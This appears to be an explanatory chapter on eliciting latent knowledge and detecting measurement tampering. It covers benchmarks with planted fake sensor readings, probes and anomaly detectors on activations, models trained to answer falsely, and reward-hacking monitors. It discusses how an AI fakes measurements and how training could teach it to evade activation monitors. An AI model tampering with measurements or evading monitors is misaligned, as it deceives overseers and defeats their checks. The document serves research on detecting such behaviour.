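The theorem about perfect training data shows only that an indifferent training strategy may produce an evaluation simulator, and gives no probability. The result depends largely on the definition of indifference, which covers any strategy that, for all the developers know, might produce either an evaluation simulator or an honest agent. Once Friedl and colleagues have shown that an evaluation simulator can get a perfect score, the theorem follows almost immediately. It makes the argument of Christiano and colleagues precise, and shows that the argument doesn't depend on human evaluators or on how the predictor reasons.

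In their abstract, Friedl and colleagues conclude that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. Their theorem also requires indifference, which a strategy that depends only on behaviour may not satisfy. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, tends to find some kinds of perfect-scoring network more easily than others, which is called inductive bias. If it reliably found direct translators, behavioural training would work, though the feedback alone couldn't explain why. But it might just as well favour human simulators. The theorem doesn't establish which it favours, and developers who didn't know either would still have no guarantee of honesty.

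The theorem also does not cover strategies that examine the reporter's internals, if they can favour one of two agents with the same score. The penalties on complexity and computing time are attempts to do that. The objections to these penalties are individual counterexamples, so there is no general proof that such methods fail.

The theorem about learnable mistakes applies only to agents that earn the maximum reward. If one label in a million is a learnable mistake, an honest reporter loses about a millionth of its reward. Real training rarely gets that close to the maximum, and a modest bias towards honesty could outweigh the loss. Christiano and colleagues similarly argue that a method that favours the honest reporter when the data are perfect should also tolerate some small amount of error. The proof also determines the agent's answers only in training situations, and it assumes that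 those answers affect nothing except the reward. That assumption is reasonable for a reporter answering questions about recorded nights, but not for one whose answers decide what the vault does next.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so that "diamond" has a clear meaning for both. Dropping this assumption wouldn't help the training strategies, because a method that can't guarantee honesty when the variables are shared can't guarantee it in general. Without shared variables, it may not even be clear what an honest answer is.

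This result differs in kind from the impossibility for formulas over observations. No formula can give the right verdict when the footage doesn't determine it, but a reporter can also use the predictor's internal state z. If z differs between two runs with the same footage, some function r(z) gives the right answer for both, and the direct translator is such a function. But training compares reporters only on the labelled cases z₁, …, zₙ, and two reporters can agree on all of these and disagree about the looped camera. The feedback alone therefore doesn't determine which function the AI learns, though training could still produce the right one by luck, by inductive bias, or because someone found a way to recognise it by examining its internals.

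## Can tampering be detected from a model's internal activations?

In some experiments, detectors that read a model's activations have caught most cases of planted tampering, but no method has worked on every dataset and model. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes at each layer between its input and output. In the vault, they make up the predictor's internal state z.

The usual tool is a linear probe, which gives each activation a weight and adds up the results:

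score = w · z + b.

Training a probe changes only w and b, not the model, so if the probe does well, the model had probably already computed something close to the answer. But as with the two reporters, a probe for "the diamond is there" and a probe for "the camera will show a diamond" give the same answers on ordinary nights.

### A benchmark with planted tampering

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built four datasets for testing such detectors. They use "measurement tampering" for cases in which an AI falsifies several measurements at once to make a bad outcome look good. Each example consists of a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true label. The examples come in two sets:

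- In the trusted set, the cases are simple and every measurement matches the truth.
- The untrusted set has harder cases, including both real and fake positives. The detector's designer sees the measurements for these but not the true labels.

One dataset turns the vault into short Python programs. A "protector" and a "robber" act on a list that starts with a Diamond object in it, and three print statements serve as the sensors. This is a simplified fake positive:

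```python
vault = Vault([Diamond()])

# protector
vault.append(HardRock())       # as hard as a diamond
vault.max_shine = lambda: 5    # always reports a diamond's shine
Vault.__repr__ = lambda self: "Vault contents: [Diamond]"

# robber
vault.pop(0)                   # takes the diamond

# measurements
print(vault.max_shine())       # 5
print(vault.max_hardness())    # 5
print(vault)                   # Vault contents: [Diamond]
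```

An untouched vault would print the same three lines. But the model's input also includes the program, which is like a complete command log for a deterministic vault, so a correct checker exists. The experiment tests whether researchers can find one without any examples labelled as fake.

Roger and colleagues generated the programs from 29 simple kinds of action, which never produce a fake positive, and 76 harder ones. Each version of the dataset has 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted training programs. Of the untrusted programs, 40% are real positives and 10% are fake positives. In another 15% the three measurements disagree, and in the rest all three are negative.

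| Dataset | What the model reads | Measurements | Hidden truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | a Python program | shine, hardness, printed text | the diamond is still in the list |
| Generated stories | an AI's plan for earning a set profit | what an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phone and in the transactions | the money is in the account |
| Text properties | a text and a list of conditional edits | whether the edited text has positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | the last condition holds |
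| Function correctness | a task, its tests and a program | the test results | the program is correct |

The score, called the AUROC, is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. At 0.93, the detector ranks the fake above the real positive in 7% of pairs.

### Training a detector without labelled fakes

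All the methods start from a language model (350 million to 7 billion parameters) that can predict the measurements. The methods differ in how they use the untrusted set.

**Probing for evidence of tampering** means training a probe to separate trusted cases from cases where the measurements disagree. If the hardness reading indicates a diamond and the shine reading doesn't, something has probably interfered. Botched tampering leaves this kind of visible evidence, and the researchers hope that the model represents successful tampering in a similar way, so that the probe also reacts to fakes in which every measurement agrees.

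**Probing after concept erasure** first removes the information that the probe should not rely on. Let d be the difference between the average activations of untrusted cases in which every measurement is positive and those in which at least one is negative, and let d̂ be d scaled to length 1. The method replaces z with

z′ = z − (z · d̂) d̂,

and then trains a probe on the trusted set.

Suppose the activations were just two numbers. The first is 1 if every measurement will be positive and −1 otherwise, and the second is 1 if the diamond is there and −1 otherwise. In trusted cases the two numbers always agree, so a probe could rely on either. If a fifth of the untrusted positives are fake, d is (2, 1.6). Removing that direction leaves one number per case, which is 0.16 for a real positive, −0.16 for a negative and −1.41 for a fake positive. A probe that learns from trusted cases that higher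 means "diamond" will then rank real positives above fake ones.

With no fakes in the untrusted set, real positives and honest negatives would both end up at 0, and the probe would have nothing to learn from. The gap between them widens as the number of fakes increases. This fits the experimental finding that concept erasure did best on the diamond data when fakes were common relative to real positives.

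**Exclusion fine-tuning** retrains the whole model instead of adding a probe. The model has one output for each measurement and another for "all measurements positive". The method trains the individual outputs on every case, but trains the combined output without the untrusted positives, which are the only cases where successful tampering would teach it to predict "yes". The combined output therefore learns "yes" only from trusted cases, where the diamond really is there.

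### How close did the detectors come?

Roger and colleagues compared these methods with two baselines: training the model on the trusted set alone, and using the measurement predictor's own confidence. They used a probe trained on the true labels as a ceiling.

| Dataset | Best result without true labels | Compared with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | evidence probing, 0.93 | at most 0.07 lower |
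| Generated stories | evidence probing, well above the baselines | far below a nearly perfect ceiling |
| Text properties | evidence probing, above the baselines | not close |
| Function correctness | nothing beat the baselines | a large gap |

According to the paper's results section, no method came close to the ceiling on the diamond data, but its summary table lists four that did. The gap in dispute is small, because evidence probing reached 0.93 and no ceiling can be higher than 1.

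Exclusion fine-tuning scored 0.89 on the diamond data and failed on the other three datasets. It probably didn't succeed on the diamond data for the intended reason, since leaving the untrusted positives out of training altogether, even for the individual outputs, scored 0.90.

In each version of the diamond dataset, the researchers withheld a quarter of the harder actions from training. Encouragingly, the detectors did about as well on programs built from those actions as on familiar ones, whereas a list of forbidden commands would have missed any new form of tampering.

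Two other checks make it less clear what the detectors had found. When the researchers replaced Python's keywords and symbols with arbitrary letters, the scores barely changed, which suggests that the model relied mostly on patterns in this dataset and not on its knowledge of Python. Evidence probing failed on a version of the stories that stated whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering, apparently because the probe learned to detect whether the auditor would notice rather than whether somebody was tampering. Training the entire model instead of a probe worked much better, and some variants scored 0.90 to 0.95.

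The diamond score also leaves out cases where the diamond survives even though somebody has tampered with a sensor, as happens in three out of ten looping runs. Roger and colleagues dropped such programs from the test data because a detector of missing diamonds and a detector of tampering could each remove the reward for faking. The score therefore doesn't distinguish probes that detect missing diamonds from probes that detect tampering. A vault owner who wants to know whether the diamond is there needs a probe that detects missing diamonds.

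### Is the diamond visible for the usual reason?

A detector could also learn what normal successes look like inside the model and flag everything else. Paul Christiano described this idea, called mechanistic anomaly detection, in the Alignment Research Center's 2022 post *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. The owner starts with runs in which nobody tampered and the camera showed a diamond, and looks for an explanation of how the predictor's computations produce that image. When the predictor produces the same image on a new run, the owner checks whether the explanation still applies.

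In normal runs, the image stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same stable object. If a thief swaps the diamond for a replica between two frames, the image also stays the same, but only because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. The normal explanation fails even if the replica matches the diamond atom for atom. In principle, this method could therefore detect the replica that passed the camera, scale and light-beam checks, provided the predictor represents the swap.

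The post concedes that ARC had no adequate definition of an "explanation", and that finding one for a large network might prove impossible. Experimenters have used statistics as a stand-in. They record activations on trusted cases, work out the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ, and measure how unusual a new case is by its Mahalanobis distance:

distance = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)).

This distance accounts for how activations normally vary together. Suppose one activation tracks "the camera will show a diamond" and another tracks "the diamond is there". Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and on trusted nights their correlation is 0.9. If both equal 1 on a given night, the distance is about 1.0. If the first is 1 and the second is −1, as they might be when the footage is looped, the distance is about 4.5, although neither value is unusual by itself.

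A large distance shows that the activations are unusual, but not why. A new way of guarding the diamond without tampering with the sensors might also produce unusual activations.

### Models trained to give wrong answers

Researchers can test these ideas more directly on models they have trained to give false answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 such models, one for each combination of eight base models and twelve sets of questions. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow a false rule when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for instance, the false rule was to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

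The hardest test was to train a probe on Alice's easy questions and apply it to Bob's hard ones, so the training data contained no cases in which the model answered falsely. The best method scored 0.79. A probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers scored 0.53 on the same test, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts scored 0.87 on her hard questions. The best method therefore recovered about three-quarters of the gap between 0.53 and 0.87. Without the increase in difficulty, it recovered 89% of the gap.

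The training data did not determine this outcome. For Alice, the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so the probe could have learned to predict either. When the name changed to Bob, probes on the middle layers mostly kept giving the correct answer, while some on the later layers switched to Bob's false answer. A designer who chose a late layer could get the equivalent of a human simulator. Using only Alice's questions, Mallen and colleagues always picked the earliest layer where the probe did nearly as well as it did on any layer.

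They also tried contrast-consistent search, which needs almost no labels. It looks for a probe whose probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1. These probes rarely copied Bob's false answers, but they recovered only 54% of the gap in the hard test. Adding the rest of the questions, including Bob's, as unlabelled training data cut that to 15%.

Mallen and colleagues built an anomaly detector by fitting the Mahalanobis distance to probe outputs on Alice's easy questions. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. But the name "Bob" never appeared in the detector's training data, so it might have reacted to an unfamiliar name rather than a false answer.

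### What happened when the names varied?

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) made that shortcut harder to use by replacing Alice and Bob with 16 names of each type and testing the detectors on unseen names. In a comparison on one model, the detector did worse on most tasks, often by a wide margin.

A detector using the Mahalanobis distance on activations now averaged 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B, the more capable model. Scores varied widely between tasks. On arithmetic, the typical detector scored between 0.86 and 0.97. On classifying reviews as positive or negative, it scored 0.49 for Mistral and 0.53 for Llama, no better than guessing, even though Llama had learned the false rule for that task.

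Adding more detectors of the same kind would probably not help much. Across tasks and layers, the scores of two detectors that read activations correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with the Mahalanobis detector's scores. Detectors that estimated how much each part of the network affected the answer were more independent, with a correlation of about 0.60, but simply combining the two types did not improve the results.

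These detectors had to work without labelled examples of bad behaviour, which a more recent design supplies. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes a monitor that reads a language model's activations as the model generates text and estimates the probability that the text contains reward hacking. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of the model, one on ordinary instructions and one on examples of reward hacking. A sparse autoencoder then converts the activations into a small number of active features, which a classifier takes as input.

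Labels make the classifier easier to train, but they create another shortcut problem. If every example of cheating comes from one fine-tuned version of the model, the classifier could learn to recognise that version instead of the cheating. Including examples in which the same version behaves honestly would help to prevent this.

### From a score to an alarm

A high AUROC can still mean many missed cases, because an owner has to choose a threshold. Suppose the scores for honest and tampered runs follow normal curves of equal width, and the owner allows false alarms on 1% of honest runs:

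| AUROC | Share of tampered runs caught |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50% |
| 0.93 | 41% |
| 0.82 | 15% |
| 0.74 | 8% |

If one run in a hundred involves tampering, even the best of these detectors raises about two false alarms for every correct one. A stricter threshold would catch more fakes but also reject more honest work. Roger and colleagues chose thresholds for the diamond data by fitting two normal curves to the unlabelled scores. They aimed to let 5% of the fakes through, and 3.8% got past evidence probing. With an AUROC of 0.93 and curves of equal width, a threshold that lets 3.8% of fakes through would reject about 38% of the real positives.

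Whether this is good enough depends on how the owner uses an alarm. Johnston and colleagues think anomaly detection may be useful when the stakes are low, because developers can collect the flagged cases and correct the model over time. Catching the first theft of an irreplaceable diamond is much harder.

A less accurate detector is enough to remove the incentive to fake. In the original vault, a detector with an AUROC of 0.82 and a 10% false-alarm rate would catch about half the loops. If the owner withheld the reward whenever the alarm went off, guarding would earn 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and looping about 0.5, so the agent would do better by guarding. But this calculation assumes that loops stay as easy to detect once the agent is penalised for them.

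### Can a model learn to evade the detector?

Training an agent against a detector can reward evading the detector as well as honesty, as it did for the block-moving agent in Uesato and colleagues' simulation. That detector did not read the agent's activations. A detector that does might be harder to fool, because the agent needs some representation of its plan to carry it out. But if the same network produces both the behaviour and the activations, training could shift the activations away from the direction w without changing the behaviour.

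Roger and colleagues did not test this. Their datasets were fixed, and nothing in them was trying to escape detection. They explain their optimism in a follow-up post, *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, where they argue that tampering differs from ordinary mistakes in ways that should show up inside a model. Failed tampering attempts leave evidence, and faked measurements agree with one another for a different reason than real ones do. They acknowledge that they had no precise definition of the structure a dataset needs for this to work.

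One commenter shared METR's worry about penalising detected cheating, and argued that a smart enough AI would eventually find evasion easier than behaving well. The commenter thought that flattering the people who rate an answer shades into helping them, so training could move a model smoothly towards flattery that the detector misses. They saw overwriting the reward as a more distinct act, which a model might never try if its early training rewarded honest work. Someone replied that they hoped serious tampering would always be clearly different in the AI's "mind", so that a fixed detector could keep working as the AI improved. Neither side had experimental evidence for its prediction.

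A successful agent could also leave the detector with too little training data. Evidence probing needs cases in which the measurements disagree, and training the agent removes those cases first, because faking only some of the measurements earns no reward. Roger and colleagues suggest creating replacements by asking people to produce partial tampering or by training a model to tamper in a safe environment.

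The trusted set is harder to replace. Its labels must come from cases that people understand well enough to rule out tampering, such as nights when the agent used only familiar commands or when an inspector tested the stone the next morning. If the trusted positives include a few looped nights, a method that learns "normal" from them will treat looping as normal. Evidence probing could also penalise an AI for stopping a thief from looping the sensors, because the predictor may represent the attempted tampering even though the diamond is safe.
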